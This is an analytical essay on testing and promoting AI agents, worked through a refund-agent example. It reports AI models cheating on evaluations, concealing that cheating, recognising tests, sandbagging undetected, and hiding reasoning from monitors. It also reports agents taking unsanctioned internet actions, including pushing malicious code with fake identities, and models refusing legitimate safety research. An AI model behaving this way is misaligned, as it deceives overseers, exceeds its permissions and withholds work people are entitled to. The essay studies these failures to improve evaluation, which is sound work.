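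The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this late-2025 model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A crude extrapolation from those two points gives a 90% horizon of roughly seven minutes.

A vendor could truthfully say that the same agent handles tasks of nearly five hours, at a 50% success rate, or of less than half an hour, at an 80% success rate. An owner who needs the agent to be right 95% of the time shouldn't rely on either figure. She should set the success rate first and then ask for results at that rate. She should also check that a new model has improved at that rate, since the length of task a model completes 50% of the time can grow a great deal while the length it completes 80% of the time hardly changes.

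Scoring rules can change a result even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

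| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the confidence interval for the 71-hour figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

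Tests for admission to production should count cheating as failure, because the owner needs to know whether the agent can do the job within the limits set for it. Counting cheating as success comes closer to measuring what the agent can achieve by any means, which might help in estimating the damage it could do. Discarding the attempts probably favours the agent if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do honestly.

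A scorer that checks only the outcome will miss some rule violations. In τ-bench, an agent passes if the final database matches the reference and its replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore pass after returning an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the rules require. Similarly, the shop's agent might mark a parcel as received when nobody has checked, and the refund would still be correct if the parcel had arrived.

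Asking the agent whether it followed the rules isn't a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The owner therefore needs to score the agent's recorded actions as well as the final refund. She should also test the agent with the instructions it will have in production, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

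### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes training two reasoning models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from users. Covert actions became much rarer in tests. But the models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this reasoning itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in production.

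Newer models also reason about their tests. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" to mean acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure.

OpenAI looks for metagaming in Astra's written chain of thought, so it can miss reasoning that Astra doesn't write down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In experiments that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. These experiments show what Astra can do under pressure, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than its predecessor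 to break security and safety restrictions. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Better tests may reduce the problem. According to Nexairi, AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The models could not reliably distinguish the scenarios from real deployment, and AISI found no confirmed sabotage. However, two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused safety-related research tasks. An owner would also want to know about these refusals before release, since an agent that refuses legitimate work is of little use.

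A model can also behave worse when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. In the Anthropic incidents described earlier, models attacked real companies partly because they thought the companies were part of an exercise. A test score can therefore be too high or too low, so the owner can't correct it by subtracting a fixed margin.

She can at least check for the effect by running the same complaints twice, once with real-looking names and order numbers and once for "Test Customer, 1 Example Street". Any consistent difference in the agent's decisions is a warning. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

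### Actions outside the task

Some tests measure whether an agent stays within its task. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The task was to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

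Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The rate per run is more informative than the count of actions, because most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Even the runs weren't fully independent, since one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

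AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions in the public products. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise appear solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents sometimes went beyond it even with correct instructions. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope.

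These conditions make 10 in 122 a poor estimate of how often a business agent would act outside its task. It is better evidence that a model can do so unprompted.

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Because the attacks were simulated, the result doesn't show how often Astra would attempt one in production.

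By contrast, in OpenAI's own simulation, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be correct, because Astra may behave better in ordinary coding but be more willing or more able to attack other systems in the situations AISI simulated. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, and a flag for misbehaviour isn't the same as an attack.

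An owner who saw only one of these results could easily choose the wrong model. Her refund agent does neither kind of work, but OpenAI's tasks are closer in one respect, because they came from routine use. AISI's result would deserve more weight if her agent could run code and reach the internet. Developers also act on such tests, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but they have the advantage of knowing exactly how they ran them.

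### Bringing tests closer to live work

Defenders of evaluation can reply that most of these problems come from testing an agent on the wrong material. If so, an organization should test the agent on cases from the organization's own work. It can replay past cases, run the agent on new ones without using its output, and add invented cases to the live queue.

A replay uses real complaints, with their typing errors and missing order numbers, so its cases are usually more representative than invented ones and give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's simulation applies a similar idea on a large scale. But a replay becomes less realistic once the agent departs from what staff did. If the agent asks for a photograph that the support worker never requested, the record contains no reply. The owner can have a language model play the customer, but then the result depends partly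 on how well that model imitates customers.

Shadow operation tests the agent on this month's claims and the current order database, so it catches changes that a replay of last year's cases would miss, such as a new product with unusual return conditions. But it can't show how fraudsters will respond once the agent starts paying claims.

The owner can use seeded cases to test the agent as well as to check her reviewers. The agent handles them in its actual setting, with its live credentials and spending limits, and she knows the right answer to each. They work best for specific dangers, such as a planted instruction to ignore the returns policy. They can't reveal a trick she hasn't thought of, and the agent's pass rate on them doesn't estimate its live error rate unless they resemble the real mix of cases.

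None of this establishes how closely test scores track live results, because Rabanser and colleagues, METR and AISI measured agents under test conditions. There is evidence that pre-release tests miss problems, including the failures that OpenAI found only when it began limited internal use of its model for long tasks. Bousetouane's readiness index predicted the results of a separate exam, but that exam also consisted of artificial traps.

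The owner can check how well the agent's test accuracy predicts its accuracy on live claims. Before release, she records its test accuracy for each type of claim. After release, a worker decides a random sample of the agent's live claims without seeing its answers. She measures the agent's accuracy against those decisions and compares it with the test results. Suppose the agent scored 98% on routine claims and 70% on disputed ones in the test, then 97% and 50% in the live audit. She could keep using the test for routine claims, but should leave disputed ones to staff until she finds out what the test cases lacked.

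She should repeat the comparison when the agent changes. If versions that score higher in the test also do better in the audits, the test is useful for choosing between them, even if its scores are consistently a few points too high. If a new version gains five points in the test and none in the audit, its developers may have tuned it to the test cases. She then needs new cases before she relies on the score again.

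## How much evidence an evaluation threshold needs

A test can have the right kinds of cases but too few of them. If the refund agent gets 20 out of 20 past cases right, its score is perfect, but an agent that fails one time in ten would do the same about 12% of the time. Before the owner relies on a score, she needs to know how often the agent could fail and still earn it.

### What a clean record shows

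Suppose the agent fails on each case with the same probability p, and a failure on one case makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. It gets through one case cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate they can't rule out:

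highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clean cases, this is 13.9%. GitLab uses the same example to warn that 20 successes out of 20 don't demonstrate 99% reliability. The last column of the table assumes the shop handles 40 refunds a day.

| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Half a day |
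| 50 | 5.8% | Just over a day |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.5 days |
| 299 | 1.0% | 7.5 days |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 75 days |

With more than about 30 cases, the owner can divide 3 by the number of cases to get the bound. Showing a failure rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many cases. "95% confidence" means that the method gives a bound that is too low at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this particular agent's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

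The formula applies to hard gates. A vendor who reports no unauthorised payments in 50 test cases has shown that the rate is probably below 5.8%. A shop with 40 refunds a day could still make about two unauthorised payments a day within that limit. GitLab's *UX maturity guidelines for AI-assisted features* ask for at least 500 evaluations, concentrated on the known areas of risk, when a feature could do serious harm. Even if all 500 found no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.6%.

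A test can allow for failures if it includes more cases. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, the owner needs 299 cases with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. She has to choose one of these plans before the test. If she plans for 299 cases and extends the test only because the agent has failed once, she gives it a second chance to pass that the 95% confidence level doesn't account for.

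### Scores below 100%

Most thresholds allow some failures, and a percentage alone doesn't show how many cases were tested. GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines* give the example of requiring at least 85% of explanations to be technically correct. An agent could meet this threshold with 17 correct out of 20 or 425 out of 500. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95% in the first case, and from 82% to 88% in the second. GitLab therefore advises teams to report counts and uncertainty as well as percentages, and to say when a pilot is too small to support a claim.

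GitLab's worked example, which uses invented numbers, shows how easily a small pilot can mislead. The team tests its agent for repairing failed builds on 30 past failures of three kinds, running it three times on each, for a total of 90 runs. For configuration errors, reviewers accept 27 of 30 fixes, or 90%, against a threshold of 85%. The agent passes, but an agent whose fixes deserved acceptance only 80% of the time would also pass about one time in four.

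The agent also commits no violations in 90 runs, and GitLab concludes that the true rate is below roughly 3%. It calls this evidence rather than proof. The formula gives 3.3% for 90 independent runs, but these runs aren't independent, because an agent that respects its limits on a particular failure the first time will probably do so the second and third times. If the repeats always went the same way, the team would effectively have 30 cases, and the bound would be 9.5%.

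The team also ran ten negative tests, in which someone tried to get the agent to exceed its permissions. It refused or escalated all ten. These cases are the most likely to produce a violation, and after only ten tests without one, a failure rate of up to 26% is still plausible. The 90 ordinary runs don't lower that limit much if nothing in them prompted the agent to exceed its permissions.

### Applying this to published promotion rules

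Some of the promotion schemes described earlier give both a percentage and a number of cases, so we can calculate how often an agent that falls short would pass. The table assumes independent cases and a single check.

| Rule | Passing result | True accuracy of an agent that falls short | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baqar and colleagues, acting with approval | 26 of 30 | 80% | 26% |
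| Baqar and colleagues, acting alone within narrow bounds | 45 of 50 | 85% | 22% |
| Baqar and colleagues, full autonomy | 95 of 100 | 90% | 6% |
| AIP, Trusted | 46 of 50 | 90% | 43% |
| AIP, Autonomous | 49 of 50 | 95% | 28% |

AIP looks worse partly because its agents in the table fall short by only two points, while the others fall short by five. An agent with a true accuracy of 87%, five points below AIP's 92% bar, would pass 20% of the time. But 92% is the level at which AIP stops requiring human approval, and its window of 50 verdicts is too small to distinguish a 92% agent from a 90% one. Even an agent with a true accuracy of 93% would miss the bar in 27% of checks.

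Baqar and colleagues also require zero policy violations over the last 100 deployments. An agent that violates policy in 1% of deployments has a 37% chance of passing this test, which is too high for the final step before full autonomy.

Bara counts cycles of work instead of cases, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much people check in each cycle. It suggests initially checking 20% of outputs for agents whose work people only sample. If an agent produces 25 outputs in each of eight cycles, reviewers check 40 of the 200. Even if they find no failures, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7.2%. In Bara's illustrative scenario, two sampled software tests are correct, but one that nobody sampled contains an error. Bara refers teams with enough data to the established methods of statistical quality control, which factories use to decide how many items from a batch to inspect.

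### Why repeated checks let weak agents through

The chances in the table are for one check. AIP recalculates an agent's accuracy as verdicts arrive, so an agent that misses the threshold may pass a later check without having improved.

Suppose the agent is truly 90% accurate and AIP checks its record only after 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 verdicts. These five windows don't overlap, so each gives the agent an independent 43% chance of passing. The chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.57^5, or about 94%. AIP also checks all the windows in between, which can only raise that chance.

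Demotion corrects some of these mistakes. A Trusted agent keeps its level until its score falls below 90%, which will happen repeatedly to an agent whose true accuracy is 90%. If nothing else about it changed, that agent would be Trusted between 43% and 62% of the time, depending on how often its score was exactly 90%. AWS's rule is harder to pass through brief luck because the score has to stay above the entry threshold for a whole window.

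A company that counts clean actions since the last incident has the same problem. An agent that fails once in 100 actions has only a 5% chance of completing any particular run of 299 without a failure. But if the count restarts after every failure, the agent will eventually complete such a run, on average after about 1,900 actions. The company would then wrongly conclude that the agent's failure rate is below 1%.

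Sequential testing uses a rule that remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s for inspecting wartime production. The evaluator first chooses an accuracy that would be too low and one that would be good enough, say 90% and 95%. The agent starts with a score of 1. After each correct decision, the evaluator multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, because the better agent is slightly more likely to make a correct decision. After each failure, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. The agent qualifies when its score reaches 20.

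This works because the score of an agent with a true accuracy of 90% doesn't grow on average. The score rises by a factor of 1.056 nine times in ten and halves one time in ten, so the average factor is 1. If more than 5% of such agents reached 20, their average score would be above 1, so no more than 5% can ever qualify, even if she checks after every refund for years.

An agent needs at least 56 correct decisions to qualify, plus about 13 more for each failure. An agent that is 98% accurate would need about 77 decisions on average, and one that is 95% accurate would need about 180. The main advantage over a fixed-length test is that very good agents need fewer decisions, since a fixed test would have to be long enough for the doubtful ones. An agent whose accuracy lies between the two chosen figures may take a long time to qualify or never do so. If the developers replace the agent's model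 during the test, the score should go back to 1, because the earlier decisions came from a different agent.

If the owner would rather not multiply ratios, she can schedule a fixed number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. With five checks, she would use 99% confidence at each, so that the total chance of error is no more than 5%. Showing a failure rate below 1% would then take 459 actions without a failure instead of 299.

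### The problem in its purest form

Sequential testing can't produce much evidence about failures that almost never happen. Kalra and Paddock showed this for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. They asked how far the cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

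"Driving to Safety", a RAND report on self-driving cars, applies the zero-failure formula with each mile as a trial. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

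Google's fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the same formula, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. It would have been absurd to think the cars were that dangerous, but for reasons other than the mileage.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't show the cars were safe before the public used them. They called for other ways of testing and for regulations that could change as evidence came in. They also noted that reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) and reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) were common enough to test with a few million miles of driving.

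Developers later followed roughly that course. They rehearsed dangerous situations in simulation and on closed tracks, kept safety drivers in the cars at first, and then removed them in limited areas before expanding to others. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, compares its driverless cars with human drivers largely on injuries and airbag deployments, while its evidence on deaths accumulates more slowly. These methods don't reduce the amount of driving needed to measure death rates directly, so companies accepted that some of the evidence would arrive only after release and used common accidents as a guide to rare ones.

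The shop owner can do something similar by counting the agent's blocked attempts to exceed its limits, which will be more common than completed breaches. This assumes that an agent with fewer blocked attempts also has fewer disasters, an assumption that fails if the disasters have a different cause.

### Where the threshold should come from

None of this tells the owner which failure rate to aim for. The schemes' round numbers, such as 90%, 95% and 99%, take no account of what a failure costs. For the decision to stop reviewing the agent's actions, she can calculate the threshold from her own costs. Dropping human review saves money when

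failure rate × loss per failure × share of failures the reviewer catches < cost of one review

Reviewing an action saves, on average, the agent's failure rate times the cost of a failure times the share of failures the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent issues refunds for a shop that sells workstations, and a wrong refund on one costs $2,000. A reviewer catches 60% of wrong refunds, and each review costs $3 of staff time. The break-even failure rate is 3 / (2,000 × 0.6), or 0.25%. If the agent fails more often than that, the reviews save more than they cost.

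To show at 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 0.25% of the time, she needs 1,197 actions without a failure. A shop that makes 40 such refunds a day would take a month to reach that number, but one that makes two a day would take about 20 months. Even a suitable agent could easily fail the test, because one with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well below break-even, has only a 30% chance of completing 1,197 actions without a failure.

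An owner might reasonably object that 95% confidence is too demanding for a question about saving $3. *Driving to Safety* mentions that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for individual components. At that level she would need 277 clean actions, and at 99% she would need 1,840. She could also use her best estimate of the failure rate instead of a pessimistic one. If she started by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, her estimate after n clean actions would be 1/(n + 2), which falls to 0.25% after 398. Requiring only 398 is defensible for an ordinary commercial decision that she can reverse next week, but harder to defend for one that exposes the shop to a loss it couldn't absorb.

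The result depends on how good the reviewers are. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's reviewers did no better, the break-even rate would rise to 1.1% and about 270 clean actions would be enough. Worse reviewers make it easier to justify removing review, because a review that catches little is worth little. But this compares bad review only with no review, and the owner should also consider fixing the review or replacing it with an automated check.

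The 1,197 figure assumes that somebody notices every failure, which may not be true if the reviewers also supply the agent's record. If they catch 60% of failures, 1,197 actions with no recorded failures show only that the true rate is below about 0.42%, and she would need 1,996 actions to meet the original threshold. She can still decide whether the reviews are worth their cost without knowing the catch rate. The failures that reviewers record are the ones that review prevents, so she can multiply the recorded failure rate by $2,000 and compare the result with $3. This comparison doesn't tell her how often the agent is wrong.

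### What breaks the calculation

Every number so far depends on the cases being independent, and refund claims often aren't. If 200 of the 1,197 customers are returning the same faulty graphics card, the agent can get all 200 right by understanding the fault once, so together they provide little more evidence than one case. In live work, the same dependence makes failures happen together. An agent that misreads a new clause in the returns policy will misread it for every customer it applies to, and so will every other copy of the agent.

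The break-even formula also uses a single figure for the loss, although failures vary widely in severity. Suppose one action in 10,000 leaks the customer database, at a cost of $500,000. That adds an average of $50 to the cost of every action, ten times what $2,000 refunds add if 0.25% of them go wrong. Yet there is an 89% chance that 1,197 actions would pass without a leak. The owner can calculate the expected loss separately for each type of failure, but she will have no data on the worst type, which may account for most of the total. It's better to remove the agent's ability to cause such a failure than to estimate how often it would happen.

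A clean record can also mean that the dangerous situation never came up. GitLab (2026) describes how a small team used AI agents to help replace the system that limits how often users can make certain requests. Early in the rollout, the old and new systems agreed on everything, but one engineer suspected that there hadn't been enough traffic to trigger the limits and decided to exceed them. A later batch of changes ran in shadow mode for days and appeared to match the old system. When the team switched on enforcement, a small share of users briefly got errors because the new code dropped an identifier for some people who weren't logged in. The comparison had flagged the difference, but it was buried among ordinary mismatches.

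This fault was in software that agents had helped to write rather than in an agent's own decisions, but the same arithmetic applies. Only trials in which the failure could have happened count. If 12 of 1,197 refunds have a photograph that doesn't match the product, the owner has 12 trials of whether the agent notices a mismatch. Even if the agent catches all 12, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22%.

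Conditions also change, so a failure rate measured in October may not hold during the January returns rush. At 40 refunds a day, the agent needs 30 days to handle 1,197. If its vendor updates the model every month, the agent may never complete the test on one version. The owner shouldn't combine live records from two versions to complete it.

Fraudsters invalidate the calculation more completely, because the formulas treat each claim as a random draw from the same pool, and fraudsters choose which claims to submit. When a fraudster knows of a weakness, the agent's failure rate on their claims is close to 100%, and no number of tests on ordinary refunds can bound that rate.

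Graders sometimes pass wrong decisions and fail correct ones. If they wrongly fail 1% of correct decisions, a perfect agent has almost no chance of a clean record over 1,197 actions, so someone should recheck every recorded failure. The grading scale can also hide errors. AIP counts a partly correct diagnosis as half, so an agent with 42 correct verdicts and eight partly correct ones scores 92% and can act without approval, although it got something wrong in 16% of cases.

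### When a small sample is enough

People who favour limits can reasonably reply that the shop doesn't need to know the failure rate precisely if failures cost little. The break-even formula supports this. In the table, only the loss changes, while the $3 review and the 60% catch rate stay the same.

| Loss per failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean actions needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | 29 |
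| $500 | 1% | 299 |
| $2,000 | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| $20,000 | 0.025% | About 12,000 |

With a $50 cap, 29 clean refunds are enough, which is less than a day's work. If the payment system also holds each refund for 24 hours, and staff use that time to recover half the money that would otherwise be lost, the average loss per failure falls to $25, the break-even rate rises to 20%, and 14 clean refunds are enough.

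The cap also limits the loss when the assumptions fail. Suppose the 29 clean refunds were lucky, or a fraudster finds a trick the next morning, and every payment the agent makes is wrong. With a limit of $2,000 a day and someone checking the account each evening, the shop loses at most $2,000 before the owner stops the agent. Reviewing all 40 refunds a day costs $120, so the shop would save money by skipping review if such a loss happened less than about once every 17 days, even if reviewers would have caught every bad payment.

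However, she can use break-even only to decide whether review is worth paying for. An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong might cost less to run without review than with it and still be too unreliable to use, especially if many of its mistakes are refusals, because a payment cap doesn't limit the harm they do. She can make refusals reversible by letting customers appeal to a member of staff, but she then has to count the cost of the appeals and of losing customers who leave without appealing.

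The small sample also supports only the permission she calculated it for. Twenty clean refunds leave a 13.9% failure rate plausible. At that rate, 100 unreviewed refunds would lose $695 if each were for $50, and $27,800 if each were for $2,000. Reviewing 100 refunds of either size would cost $300.

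## How staged promotion should be designed

Suppose the refund agent has paid 29 small refunds without a mistake, which by the break-even calculation is enough to stop reviewing payments under $50. The owner still has to decide whether those refunds count as evidence for everything the agent does, or only for small refunds by this version in this shop. She must also decide who may act on the record and whether it still counts after the vendor's next update. Nobody appears to have compared different designs for staged promotion in live work, so most of these choices rest on argument and indirect evidence.

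### What a record belongs to

AIP keeps one accuracy figure for each agent, combining its graded diagnoses across all systems. Agents can label the type of problem so that a later version could keep separate figures. A single figure accumulates results quickly and is easy to enforce. If the owner kept separate records for six equally common types of action, each would take six times as long to reach a given size.

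But success at frequent, easy work can hide a weakness in rare, consequential work. If the refund agent gets 89 of 90 order lookups right but only 6 of 10 refund decisions, its overall accuracy is still 95%. Weber and Taneja avoid this by keeping a separate record for each skill. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system of agents that help scientists run computing workflows, proposes removing the need for human approval from one class of action at a time. The system's agents already edit files in the user's own folders without approval, but a person must approve every job they submit. Resubmitting a job after a repair could become automatic once there is evidence that the agents do it reliably without correction.

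AIP rejects separate records for each resource, so an agent's success in a test system counts in production. It claims that an agent with 90% accuracy at diagnosing server shortages in development will be just as accurate in production, so organisations should vary the ceiling between environments but not the standard of competence. Its suggested settings depend on this claim, because an agent must be Trusted before it can act in production, even with approval, and so has to collect the 50 executions that level requires somewhere else.

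The claim holds only if both environments have the same mix of problems. Suppose the agent correctly diagnoses 95% of routine shortages and 45% of unusual ones. If nine in ten shortages in development are routine, its accuracy there is 90%. If only half are routine in production, the same agent's accuracy there is 70%.

Production can also expose faults that don't appear elsewhere. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, which act through a robot or similar body. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected regressions. Shadow operation on live inputs found the other 40%, including unstable retries that never appeared in the isolated tests. These results may not carry over to refund agents, but retries are a problem for payments too.

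AIP is right to separate an agent's competence from the organisation's tolerance for risk, but it doesn't follow that a score earned in one environment holds in another. An organisation could find out whether its own agent's score does by grading the same version's proposals in both environments for a month and comparing the results by type of problem. In my judgement, a reasonable default for the refund agent is to keep a separate record for each type of action in each shop. Lookups wouldn't count towards refunds, and refunds under $50 wouldn't count towards larger ones.

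### What a lower stage can reveal

Testing an agent with read-only access doesn't show how it will behave when it can make changes. It may choose the right refund every time in the test, yet later pay a refund twice when the payment system is slow to confirm. Having a reviewer approve the agent's actions reveals more, but it hides the consequences of the errors the reviewer stops. If the agent proposes 100 refunds, ten of them wrong, and the reviewer stops six of those ten, the shop's accounts will show four bad payments out of 94, instead of the ten out of 100 there would have been without the reviewer.

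*READY or Not* (2026) treats the agent and its human oversight as one system. It looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the organisation's requirements, freezes that policy, and tests it together with the agent on held-out cases. On this view, removing approval creates a new system, and the old system's results don't qualify it for production. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* holds that promotion should depend on the authority an agent has already exercised, not the capability of its model. Applied strictly, this rule is circular, because an agent can't exercise authority before someone grants it. Organisations get round this by collecting partial evidence in three ways.

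| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Whether the agent agrees with staff who haven't seen its answer | Whether its payments go through correctly; how fraudsters respond to them |
| Graded proposals | Whether the agent's reasons were right, even in cases staff wouldn't have looked at | The same, and errors that a persuasive explanation hides from the grader |
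| Small live exposure | Retries, double payments and customers' reactions | Rare failures, and failures above the trial's limits |

Shadow operation is the safest stage because it blocks all side effects. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends it for measuring how often real inputs differ from those in testing and for finding privacy leaks before they do harm. The recorded cases can then become tests for later versions.

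Live trials need tighter design. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what an organisation can limit, including the share of requests, the customers exposed, the tools, the number of calls and the running time. The trial needs a stopping condition and someone with the authority to stop it. The agent must not change itself during the trial, or it will no longer be the agent the organisation tested. For agents that modify records, the paper suggests that shadow operation or approval may be better than live exposure.

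That is sensible advice for a first stage, but an owner who stopped there would not learn how the agent handles unreviewed payments. If the shop capped each refund at $50 and let the agent pay one in ten of the 40 daily refunds, it would risk at most $200 a day. Organisations could learn which stages are worth the delay by recording the stage where each fault first appeared. *Governed Capability Evolution* provides only part of that comparison because neither of its two methods let the agent act.

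In our judgement, again, the shop could sensibly run the agent in shadow for two weeks, then grade its proposals and require approval for them, then let it pay a random tenth of small refunds live. These refunds should be selected at random because staff who choose the cases may give the agent the easy ones.

### Whether a record survives a change

When the vendor replaces the model, the owner can reset the agent's track record, retest the agent, or keep its permissions and monitor it. The case for a reset is that a better version can still fail where its predecessor succeeded. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families and the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 on six benchmarks. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, consistently predicted which cases the new model would newly fail.

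The size of the loss can depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a search result is relevant. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Neither study tested agents.

A rise in overall accuracy can hide cases that the old version of an agent got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the old version decides 360 of 400 past refund cases correctly and the new one decides 372 correctly. The new version may have corrected 32 of the old version's errors and made 20 new ones. If most of those 20 cases concern gifts, the agent's earlier record on gifts is no longer useful evidence of how well it handles them.

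A full reset after every update could keep an agent on probation forever if its vendor updates it monthly. It would also give the owner a reason to delay updates that fix security faults. Retesting is a compromise. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model, the prompt templates, the document ranking method, or a large part of the documents changes. The tests check for new errors and broken constraints, not different wording.

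AWS also retests after a change to the prompt, configuration or tools, but doesn't say whether the old score carries over. If it does, the rolling window will mix scores from two versions of the agent. An agent whose performance falls from 90 to 60 would still score about 75 after 25 actions with the new version, enough to remain Trusted.

Monitoring is necessary whichever option the owner chooses, because a provider may change something without telling her. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. The paper suggests a silent change in the provider's infrastructure as the cause, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain one failure. Monitoring alone detects a bad update only after the agent has begun making mistakes.

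*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that when an owner grants an agent a permission, she also lists the kinds of change to the agent that the permission can survive. Zhang and Zhang call this list a transition envelope. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent's next action would be small. They argue against two simpler rules. Tying a permission to an exact copy of the agent's state would cancel it after harmless edits, and tying it to the agent's list of tools would miss changes to its model, memory or instructions.

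A permission can also become outdated when the agent hasn't changed. In their example, a coding agent moves from testing code to publishing it, which has very different consequences. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that the agent's surroundings can change. If a trading agent was tested in calm markets, its limits may no longer be appropriate during a crash. Shajari proposes recording which conditions each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change triggers a review of only the evidence it affects.

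Zhang and Zhang offer a formal argument without measurements, and Shajari tested his design only in simulated trading. To choose between these rules, researchers could replay tasks before and after controlled changes. Zhang and Zhang suggest counting both the actions that exceed the original permission and the harmless changes that trigger a suspension. Until someone does this, the responses below for the refund agent rest on judgement.

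| Change | Default response |
|---|---|
| New model, or new instructions for deciding refunds | Rerun the frozen cases and compare them one by one; require approval until the new version has its own record |
| New wording for replies to customers | Rerun the frozen cases; keep permissions if none gets worse |
| New tool or wider credential | Start a new record for the actions it allows |
| New clause in the returns policy | Retest and review only the claims it affects |
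| Change to the payment cap, logs or approval step | Stop payments until a person has checked that the control works |

For small refunds, the shop can rebuild a record of 29 clean cases in less than a day, so the first row puts little burden on it. An owner with a slower or more expensive process might instead accept a good retest and a period of closer review.

### Who decides on a promotion

An automatic rule treats every agent alike and isn't swayed by an impatient manager. AWS, for example, lifts restrictions once an agent's score has stayed above a threshold for a set period. But a rule can use only what someone measures, while the owner may know that a new kind of fraud has started or that next week is the busiest of the year. An independent reviewer knows less about the business than the owner does, but has less to gain from promoting the agent.

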